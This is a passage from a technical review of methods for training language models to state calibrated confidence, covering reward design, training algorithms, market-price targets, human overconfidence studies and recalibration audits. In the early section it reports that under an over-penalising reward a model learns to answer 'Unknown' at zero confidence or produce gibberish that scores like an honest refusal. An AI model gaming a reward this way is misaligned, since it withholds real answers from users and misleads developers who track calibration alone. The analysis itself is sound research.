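| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
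| Correctness minus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up on questions it is likely to get wrong. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The last row shows a fix, which is to give the logarithmic score a small enough weight that it is safe for all confidences above 1/203. A developer can forbid lower ones.

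On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero under both faulty rewards, compared with 39% to 53% under the right/wrong reward. But on BigMath, another mathematics set, the doubled penalty did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. A reward that favors failure doesn't always lead the model to learn to fail, and Tan and colleagues don't establish when it does.

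"Unknown" is sometimes an acceptable response, because some users would prefer no answer to one with a 30% chance of being right. The doubled penalty has the same 50% threshold as a test that subtracts one point for each error. With the single penalty, the model gives the answer and its 30% confidence, and the user decides whether to rely on it. The doubled penalty also gives gibberish the same reward as an honest refusal, so a developer who sees only the calibration error will think training has gone well even if the model is producing gibberish.

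### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Under every strictly safe reward, stating the true probability is best, but the rewards differ in how heavily they penalize misstating it. Tan and colleagues arrange rewards on a spectrum. The right/wrong reward is at the overconfident end, followed by a family of rewards that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence. RLCR's reward is in the middle. Rewards that penalize overconfidence more are at the other end, and the last of them is a hybrid that gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

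The table shows the average loss when the true chance is 70% and the model states 90% or 50%. "Overconfidence-4" is one of the more lenient rewards.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–logarithmic hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

These differences matter because training stops short of the optimum in practice. In experiments with three small models and several datasets, rewards nearer the underconfident end of the spectrum generally produced lower average confidence and less overconfidence. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

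A developer who worries more about false certainty than about excess doubt could therefore choose the hybrid. However, the hybrid may lower accuracy, even though it meets all the conditions for safety. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy with the hybrid and 51% with RLCR's reward.

### One reward for every risk threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, built on the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. They wanted a model that answers only when its chance of being right is above a level the user sets. They first tried putting a random threshold $t$ into each training prompt and penalizing errors by $t/(1-t)$, but this failed. The model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty.

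Their second attempt has the model always answer and state a confidence $p$. A simple rule then shows the answer to users whose threshold is at or below $p$ and withholds it from the rest. Wu and colleagues rescale the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for a withheld one. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$2p-p^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad -p^2\ \text{ if wrong}$$

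This equals RLCR's reward, since $1-(1-p)^2=2p-p^2$. RLCR's reward is therefore the average payoff over users with every level of caution, each of whom uses the stated confidence to decide whether to rely on the answer. Giving some thresholds more weight produces other proper rewards.

They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

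| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-4B, right/wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

Wu and colleagues report that their small model quantifies uncertainty better than GPT-5, then a leading model. The small model was clearly better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but its calibration error was slightly higher than GPT-5's.

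Some of this improvement carried over to SimpleQA, although the model was trained only on mathematics. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and its AUC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. The model had learned to express more doubt on unfamiliar material, but it was still far too confident. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its Brier score was 0.341, whereas always stating 6% would have scored about 0.05 (lower is better).

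The training algorithm, PPO, also produces a confidence estimate. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from what the model has written so far. After training with a plain right/wrong reward, the critic's prediction had a calibration error of only 0.061 on BeyondAIME but 0.665 on SimpleQA, which was worse than the model's stated confidence.

Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, although the program checked only the final answer. One version of the reward used the product of these confidences. A wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence at every step then gets a suitably low overall confidence of 11%, even though each step still looks fairly safe. The other version used the lowest confidence of any step, which encourages the model to identify the weakest step. This second version produced better calibrated confidences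 for individual steps, with a calibration error of 0.258 against 0.311.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add the model's confidence in its reasoning. The model states one confidence in the answer, $c_a$, and another in the reasoning that led to it, $c_r$. From RLCR's reward they subtract

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2\ \text{ if right},\qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2\ \text{ if wrong}$$

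where the two weights are positive constants. A right answer thus loses reward if the model trusted the answer more or less than the reasoning, and a wrong one loses reward for trust in the reasoning. After training on mathematics, they tested two models on six sets of other questions.

| Training | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
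| Right/wrong reward | 47.6% | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Behavioural calibration | 47.0% | 0.22 | 51.4% | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

The improvement over RLCR is modest but appeared with both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.54 with both methods, so RL-ARC lowered the model's confidence to a more suitable level without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement seems to come from the penalty on wrong answers, which gave an ECE of 0.15 when used alone, compared with 0.21 for the term for right answers alone.

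With both terms in place, the reward is no longer proper. If both weights are 1, a model that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 58% confidence. With weights of 0.1, the best figure to state is 69%. Lowering stated confidence can help on unfamiliar questions, where these models are overconfident, but it would worsen calibration where a model is already well calibrated.

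### An algorithm that exaggerates

A proper reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation causes severe overconfidence when outcomes are random.

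Suppose a model forecasts rain on mornings when the chance is 70%, and a group contains the forecasts 0.6 and 0.8 for the same morning. Under the logarithmic score, 0.8 scores 0.29 higher than 0.6 if it rains and 0.69 lower if it stays dry. Since it rains on 70% of these mornings, the two differences nearly cancel on average, and the forecast stays around 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes the two differences the same size. Training then pushes the forecast up because rainy mornings are more common than dry ones. The same happens with 0.8 and 0.95, and with higher pairs up to the top of the scale.

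In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove every forecast to the highest or lowest number available. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a given gene in real cell experiments would strongly affect a given trait of the cell.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
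| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Their fix is to leave out the division, or to use PPO or RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others. Accuracy was nearly the same in all four cases, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. Damani and colleagues trained without the division, as did Tan and colleagues.

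The problem should also arise with factual questions, not only random events. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, just as all the rain forecasts in a group are scored against the same weather. Over many questions that the model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, the division would then push confidence up in the same way.

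### Errors in the checker

These methods need a program that can check whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the stored answer exactly. For mathematics, they kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic checking can make training unstable.

Any error that remains ends up in the confidence, a risk that Tan and colleagues also acknowledge. If the checker rejects a share $a$ of right answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones, the most profitable confidence is

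$$p(1-a)+(1-p)b$$

If a checker rejects 10% of right answers because of their wording, a model that is right 90% of the time learns to state 81% confidence. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, a model that is right 30% of the time learns to state 44%. Both models appear perfectly calibrated if the developer tests each one with the checker used to train it.

The answer key also depends on somebody's judgement. If the person who compiled it believed a common misconception, a model that repeats the misconception gets the full reward for stating it with certainty. The curator's overconfidence then enters training as apparent outcomes, and the data contains no confidence figure, such as 0.9, that anyone could question. Many claims for which a developer might want a graded target, such as the main cause of a contested historical event, have no answer that a program could check.

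## Market prices and crowd forecasts as targets

A program cannot check an answer to a question about the future until the event is over, but people may already be betting on it. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, a contract pays a dollar if the event happens, and its price can be read as a probability. A developer can train one model on the prices and another on the eventual outcomes, then score both against what happened.

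Prices are available immediately, while outcomes may take months. Prices are also usually less noisy than single outcomes, but a model trained on them learns any error traders share.

### A coin flip in place of a probability

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Levy (2025) first compared the two kinds of target on a task with known answers. Levy took GSM8K mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One copy of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, received more reward the closer it came to the answer. For a second copy, Levy replaced the answer with the result of a weighted coin flip, so a problem with the answer 60 had a target of 100 with probability 0.6 and a target of 0 otherwise. A third copy received reward only for using the right format.

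After 512 problems, the copy trained on the answers was right about 75% of the time, and the format-only copy about 67.5%. The coin-flip results depended on the random seed, with one run ending closer to the copy trained on the answers and another closer to the format-only copy. Over several seeds, the average was 65% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the model usually learned nothing useful from the flips.

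Coin flips give a weak training signal because the better answer often scores worse. Suppose the right answer is 60 and the model tries both 60 and 70. When the coin gives 100, which happens 60% of the time, the squared error (on a 0–1 scale) is 0.07 lower for 70 than for 60. When it gives 0, the error is 0.13 lower for 60. On average, the error for 60 is only 0.01 lower.

Levy's training algorithm made this worse. Levy used GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation, which favours the exaggerated answer, 70. Training on the known probabilities avoids the problem, because the same attempt is best every time. In a note added in October 2026, Levy accepts that the division weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. Some of the gap between training on coin flips and training on known probabilities may therefore come from the algorithm.

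### Training on 512 market prices

For real events, Levy used market prices in place of the true probabilities. The training data were the 512 yes/no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. A search model summarised the relevant news for each question, and Qwen models of three sizes each generated a probability from the summary. The reward was the negative cross-entropy between that probability and the current price. The final scores come from the last 128 questions, which were new to the models.

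| Model | Cross-entropy with prices, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no extra training | 0.62 | |

After training, all three sizes outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. They performed about equally well, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. One question was whether Israel or Iran would break a ceasefire by a certain date. The market price was close to zero, but the summary misreported events, and the trained model answered 100%. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models.

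These scores measure closeness to the market. Levy did not compare the trained models with outcomes, so the results cannot show whether the models learned the traders' errors.

Levy also tried training on outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in outcomes. Other researchers have had better results with more questions or a corrected algorithm.

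### Forecasters trained on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass taught it the outcomes rather than how to forecast.

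On 1,265 later questions, the Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and averaging seven forecasts lowered it to 0.190. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices at the same moments scored 0.151. Training on outcomes closed less than half of the gap to the market.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, reports a similar gain for a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The forecasting company Mantic trained it on about 10,000 outcomes. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. However, the test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran to December 2025, so some of the gain could come from information in the training outcomes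 about events in the test.

One outcome can serve as the target for several forecasts. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, using only news published by each date. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so they summed the squared errors over all the answers, which gives a Brier score between 0 and 2.

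| Training | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| One date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |

Using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than two weeks before the end. Ye and colleagues also tested the model's research and judgement separately. When they gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. The articles the trained model found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. The crowd still outperformed every model they tested, and typically gave the true answer about 1.5 times as much probability as the best version of AlphaBet did.

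Some headline results look weaker next to a simple baseline. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,100 outcomes and let it search the web but not see market prices. They report that it beat every leading model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256 to its 0.254 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have beaten both with 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. Training did improve calibration, cutting the ECE from 0.185 to 0.128.

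The source of the questions also matters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* generated questions from daily news and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match gpt-oss-120b. When Ye and colleagues applied that method to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score on their own test worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. They suggest that training on articles chosen in advance did not reward the model for searching well.

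Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, object that outcomes are too slow and noisy to teach good reasoning. They had another language model, without access to the outcome, grade each stage of a forecaster's research and reasoning. To support their objection, they report that forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as forecasts without them. This could mean that outcomes fail to expose bad reasoning, or that the errors they looked for do little harm.

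Their best model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.162 before the graded training and 0.134 for the human benchmark. Grading the process avoids waiting for outcomes but makes the grader's judgement part of the target.

### How accurate prices are

Market prices have usually been more accurate than language models on the same questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 208 Manifold questions without search access. For fairness, he compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. The table shows the best individual model or trained system in each of four tests. The tests used different questions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

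| Test | Questions | Best model's Brier score | Market or human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Douven | 208 | 0.273 | 0.132 |
| Afifi and colleagues, prices hidden | 265 | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| Chai and colleagues | 126 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

These tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now. AI systems have also beaten crowds in some comparisons. Mantic's system, which had no special training at the time, beat the community forecast in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes another system that beat the market consensus on the ForecastBench test but did slightly worse than prices on a set of heavily traded markets.

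Heavily traded prices can be very well calibrated. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, examined Polymarket prices before basketball games in the 2026 NBA season. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0275, and a correction fitted to earlier games hardly improved it. These prices therefore had little correctable bias of the kind found in racetrack betting, where bettors pay too much for unlikely winners (the favourite–longshot bias). But basketball games are frequent and similar, which gives traders plenty of feedback, so this result is weak evidence that prices are calibrated for rare events such as coups.

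Thinly traded markets are less reliable. On Manifold, the person who creates a question sets its opening price, which is 50% by default. About a quarter of Douven's questions had no bets by the earliest dates he checked. A developer who collected such prices automatically would train a model on a default setting. Levy avoided this by using only the busiest markets, but that limits the training data to subjects that attract traders.

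Even in a busy market, the price can differ from the traders' average belief. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) mentions this caveat, which comes from the economist Charles Manski. Suppose all traders have the same budget and spend all of it on the side that looks underpriced to them. At a price of 0.7, the market balances when 70% of them buy "yes". Those buyers could put the probability anywhere from 0.7 to 1, and the other 30% could put it anywhere from 0 to 0.7. The average belief could therefore be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.91.

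### Whether a model can beat the prices it learned from

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model trained only on market forecasts will have difficulty surpassing those forecasts. They prefer market prices as targets when a question has few similar cases to learn from and outcomes when it has many, which matches the trade-off between noise in outcomes and bias in prices.

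The argument holds for errors that prices share, but not for random ones. Suppose that on mornings with a true 70% chance of rain, contracts cost 60 cents half the time and 80 cents the other half. Those prices have an expected Brier score of 0.22. A model trained on them learns the average, 0.70, and scores 0.21, which is better than the market. If the contracts always cost 80 cents, the model learns 0.80 and scores 0.22, the same as the market.

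A model also needs the information that the traders had. Levy's models were given a few paragraphs about each event, so they could at most learn the average price of events with similar summaries.

A direct test would train a model on prices alone and score it against outcomes. Levy trained a model this way but didn't score it against outcomes, so the evidence is indirect. On the heavily traded markets in *AIA Forecaster*, the best mixture of model and market forecasts gave the model about a third of the weight and beat either one alone. The model's forecasts therefore contained some information that the prices lacked. Training the model to match the prices would have tended to remove that information.

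Turtel and colleagues found something similar when they simulated bets with their outcome-trained model. The bets made a profit of $52 on $433 staked, almost entirely on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. Jia and colleagues trained a model to adjust the market's probability six hours before each basketball game, but the adjustments did not improve accuracy, and betting on the model's forecasts lost money in 2026.

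Giving a model the price as an input does not solve the problem either. When Afifi and colleagues showed their models market prices, every model's score moved close to the crowd's 0.189, landing between 0.186 and 0.215. None reliably beat the crowd, not even the one trained on outcomes.

### Blending prices with outcomes

A target can also combine the price with the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that accepts any forecast between the market's probability and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market says 60% and the event happens, any answer from 60% to 75% counts as correct. They also suggest rewarding a model based on the outcome while penalising it for forecasts far from the price, with a smaller penalty when few people trade.

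In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) use a weighted average to forecast whether announced takeovers will succeed. They infer the market's probability from the share price of the company being bought. Suppose the buyer offers $50 a share, the shares would fall to $30 if the deal collapsed, and they now trade at $46. That is 80% of the way from $30 to $50, so the implied probability of success is 80%. This figure depends on a guess about the share price after a collapse. If the guess were $35, the implied probability would be 73%.

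The training target for a bad ending is

$$t=\alpha(1-m)+(1-\alpha)\,y$$

where $m$ is the market's implied probability of a good ending and $y$ is 1 if the deal ended badly and 0 otherwise. A good ending includes a higher bid from someone else. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls smoothly to zero as the deal nears its end. Jajal and colleagues take $m$ from a week after the forecast date, to give traders time to absorb the news.

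If the market implies an 80% chance that a deal will succeed, the target for the probability of collapse at announcement is 0.76 if the deal later collapses and 0.06 if it succeeds. Jajal and colleagues blend market prices with outcomes because, they say, targets of 1 and 0 encourage overconfidence, especially early on, when much can still change. Averaged over similar deals, the blended target includes 30% of any error in the market's probability at the start and none at the end. At the start, blending also cuts the variance due to chance outcomes by about half, since $0.7^2=0.49$. These averages are only a guide, because the model learns to write its probabilities as text.

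They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,244 deals and tested it on 404 later ones. About 86% of deals ended well, but the scores below give good and bad outcomes equal total weight.

| Forecast | Class-balanced Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market's implied probability | 0.229 |
| Market's implied probability, recalibrated on earlier deals | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on outcomes without blending | 0.181 |
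| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on blended targets | 0.151 |

The comparison with the market is less impressive than it looks, because reweighting the Brier score changes which forecast scores best. A forecaster who knows only that 86% of deals end well would score 0.38 by forecasting an 86% chance of success for each deal and 0.25 by forecasting 50%, where lower is better. The measure therefore rewards forecasts that exaggerate the risk of failure, and Jajal and colleagues deliberately showed the model extra failed deals during training. The market's score of 0.229 is not good evidence that its prices were badly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

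The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since both versions are scored on the same measure. Blending cut the calibration part of the score from 0.081 to 0.039, but the model became slightly worse at separating good deals from bad ones. The model did not simply copy the market, since the correlation between its forecasts and the market's was 0.36, compared with 0.30 before fine-tuning.

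## Finding and correcting inherited overconfidence

A model trained on credences learns the average credence of the people who wrote them, including any error those people share. Market traders at least lose money when they are wrong, but most curators never find out which of their claims were true.

### How far people's probabilities are off

Psychologists have mostly studied such judgements with general-knowledge questions. A participant typically picks one of two answers and then gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise the usual results:

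| Stated probability | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| 0.90 | about 0.75 |
| 1.00 | about 0.80 |

The curator at the weather station, who writes 0.9 when the true rate is 0.7, is therefore only slightly more overconfident than a typical participant. Participants trusted their certainty enough to risk money on it.

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research up to that time and found overconfidence in most tasks. The amount depended heavily on difficulty. Across 16 sets of results from two of the reviewers' own experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were more confident on easier questions, but not by enough, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest ones.

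This pattern, the hard–easy effect, may not reveal much about how people think. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the effect must appear and concluded that all types of judges show it. Whatever its cause, it matters to a developer because the same curator may need a large correction on hard claims and the opposite correction on easy ones.

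Knowing a subject well did not necessarily improve calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things. The students got 76% right on both halves and were equally well calibrated on both. Weather forecasters, the main exception, were quite well calibrated, perhaps because they had years of practice stating probabilities and soon learned whether it had rained.

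People are also overconfident when asked for a range instead of a probability. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

### Clinicians and intelligence analysts

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary-care clinicians to estimate the chance of disease in four patients described to them. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research. The estimates below are medians.

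| Suspected disease | Estimate before a test | Evidence | Estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Most of the error came from the starting estimate. For the urine culture, the typical clinician raised the odds of infection ninefold after a positive result, which is exactly what the evidence supports. But the patient had no pain or difficulty urinating, and an infection was very unlikely to begin with.

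Doctors in training, experienced physicians, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants all made estimates that were too high. A developer who averaged the credences of hundreds of clinicians would get a stable number that was still too high. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* cites an earlier finding that doctors became more overconfident in their diagnoses as cases became harder.

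Experts can also be underconfident, as intelligence analysts have shown. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for events such as a country starting a war within six months. The outcome they considered more likely happened in 94% of cases, and their AUC was 0.94.

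The analysts were underconfident, especially on hard questions, the reverse of the hard–easy effect. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this reflects professional caution, because analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. A sequel, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts. These forecasts used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted into numbers.

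A developer therefore can't assume that curators are overconfident. Shrinking all their credences towards one half would improve those of typical quiz participants but make the analysts' forecasts worse.

### Why held-out labels hide the error

Held-out examples can't reveal a curator's error if the same curator labelled them. On the rain mornings, the results look like this:

| Model | Forecast | Held-out label | True rate | Error against labels | Error against outcomes |
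|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the curator's credences | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Trained on the curator's verdicts | 1.0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Accurate model, tested on credences | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

The error against outcomes here is the gap between the forecast and the share of such mornings on which it rains.

Some test labels look like outcomes but are generated from an expert's confidence. In one of their tests on urinary infections, de Vries and Thierens drew a hard label for each patient at random, using the expert's confidence as the probability. They argue, correctly, that this represents the experts' doubt better than always choosing the likelier answer. But if the curator's 0.9 generated the labels for the rain mornings, about 90% of them would say "rain", and a model that copied the 0.9 would look well calibrated however often it actually rained.

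Scoring a model against randomly chosen annotators, as Tao and colleagues do for ambiguous questions, also measures only whether the model matches the annotators. If nine in ten annotators share a misconception, the model gets a good score for stating it with 90% confidence.

### Whether credences are worse than verdicts

A curator's overconfidence is at least as hard to detect in true/false labels as in confidence labels, and in the rain example true/false labels lead to a larger error. The argument that confidence labels are worse depends on how people read them. A developer may see no need to check a label of 0.9 because it looks like a considered estimate.

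Credences can inherit a curator's overconfidence, but they are easier to correct than true/false labels. Suppose a curator assigns a credence of 0.9 to rain on one group of mornings and 0.6 on another, but it rains on 70% of the first group and 55% of the second. After checking the outcomes, a developer can lower the credences to 0.7 and 0.55. With true/false labels, both groups would have the label 1, and no correction to the model's forecasts could separate them again.

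For some conditions, a true/false verdict would have been closer to the truth than the clinicians' estimates. Their median estimate for breast cancer before testing was 5%, while the true figure was at most 0.3%. Their estimate was therefore off by almost five percentage points, while a verdict of "no cancer", counted as 0%, would have been off by at most 0.3. Rounding to "no disease" would also have been more accurate for the heart condition and the urinary infection. For pneumonia, however, the estimate of 80% was already too high, and rounding it up to a certain diagnosis would have increased the error.

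So credences are usually better material than verdicts, but much of their advantage depends on somebody checking them against outcomes.

### How many outcomes an audit needs

An audit takes claims that have the same credence and compares that number with the share that turned out true. A developer can do this before training, since it needs only the labels and the outcomes. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error of the observed share after $n$ independent outcomes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a gap $g$ between credence and true rate to be two standard errors wide, the audit needs

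$$n=\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{g^2}$$

For the curator at the weather station, $p$ is 0.7 and $g$ is 0.2, so $n$ is 21. With 21 outcomes, the expected gap reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the measured gap would still fall below it by chance about half the time. Detecting the gap in 80% of audits takes about twice as many outcomes.

| Gap between credence and true rate | Outcomes for two standard errors | Outcomes to find the gap in 80% of audits |
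|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21 | about 42 |
| 0.10 | 84 | about 170 |
| 0.05 | 336 | about 680 |
| 0.02 | 2,100 | about 4,200 |

Detecting a severe error like this curator's therefore requires few outcomes. Smaller errors require many more, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

These numbers apply to one level of credence and one kind of claim. A developer who wanted to check five levels in each of ten subjects for gaps of 0.1 would need up to about 4,200 outcomes, even by the weaker standard. The outcomes also have to be independent. Twenty-one claims about the same election may all turn out wrong for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than a single claim.

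Pooling all the forecasts into one average takes less work than checking each probability level, but it can miss errors. The Canadian analysts gave probabilities that were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. These errors cancelled out, so the average forecast was within about 0.6 percentage points of the share of events that happened. Forecasts at each level were off by 12.7 percentage points on Mandel and Barnes's measure, which is the square root of the average squared gap.

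Judging whether a forecast came true also takes work. Mandel and Barnes had two outside experts judge the outcomes, and the experts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear answer, because the forecast was too vague or the events were too mixed. The claims that are easiest to audit may also be easier to assign accurate credences to, so a good result on them doesn't guarantee good credences elsewhere.

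### Which corrections survive a shared bias

Suppose every annotator at two weather stations gives a 0.9 chance of rain on certain mornings, and it rains on 90% of those mornings at the first station but only 70% at the second. Because the labels are identical, a method that uses only the labels must treat both stations the same way. Lowering the second station's labels to correct their overconfidence would also make the first station's accurate labels too low.

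This limits what a developer can do without outcomes. The table covers the main corrections.

| Correction | What it requires | If all annotators share one bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration curve | Outcomes for similar claims | Corrects it |
| Test questions | Known answers and similar difficulty | Corrects it if the bias is the same on the real claims |
| Weighting confidence by agreement | Several annotators per example | Fails, and can raise confidence further |
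| Estimating each annotator's reliability | Many overlapping labels from each person | Fails |
| Order or bins instead of values | Credences in a consistent order | Keeps the right order if the bias is uniform, but gives no probability |
| Forced choice between two claims | Many comparisons | Keeps the right order if the bias is uniform, but gives no probability |
| Making related credences consistent | Credences for several related claims | Fails if the biased credences are already consistent |

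### Recalibration curves

A recalibration curve replaces each credence with the frequency at which claims given that credence usually turn out to be true. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1975 method by Shuford and Brown, who fitted a straight line to a person's past results and used it to correct the person's probabilities. The method also separated the loss due to poor calibration from the loss due to lack of knowledge, which recalibration cannot reduce.

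Mandel and Barnes used a curve with one adjustable constant, $a$. It turns a forecast $f$ into

$$t=\frac{f^a}{f^a+(1-f)^a}$$

Values of $a$ above 1 push forecasts towards 0 and 1, and values below 1 pull them towards one half. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of $1/a$. For the underconfident analysts, the best value was 2.2, which cut the typical deviation from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The curve was fitted and tested on the same forecasts, so the improvement on new ones would probably be a little smaller.

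The analysts used a scale with only nine values, so Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each corrected forecast to the nearest value on that scale. A forecast of 0.75 became 0.9, and 0.9 became 1. The typical deviation was then 4.6 points, almost as good. But a corrected value of 1 would be a bad training target, because it is a hard label again and gives the exceptions no probability.

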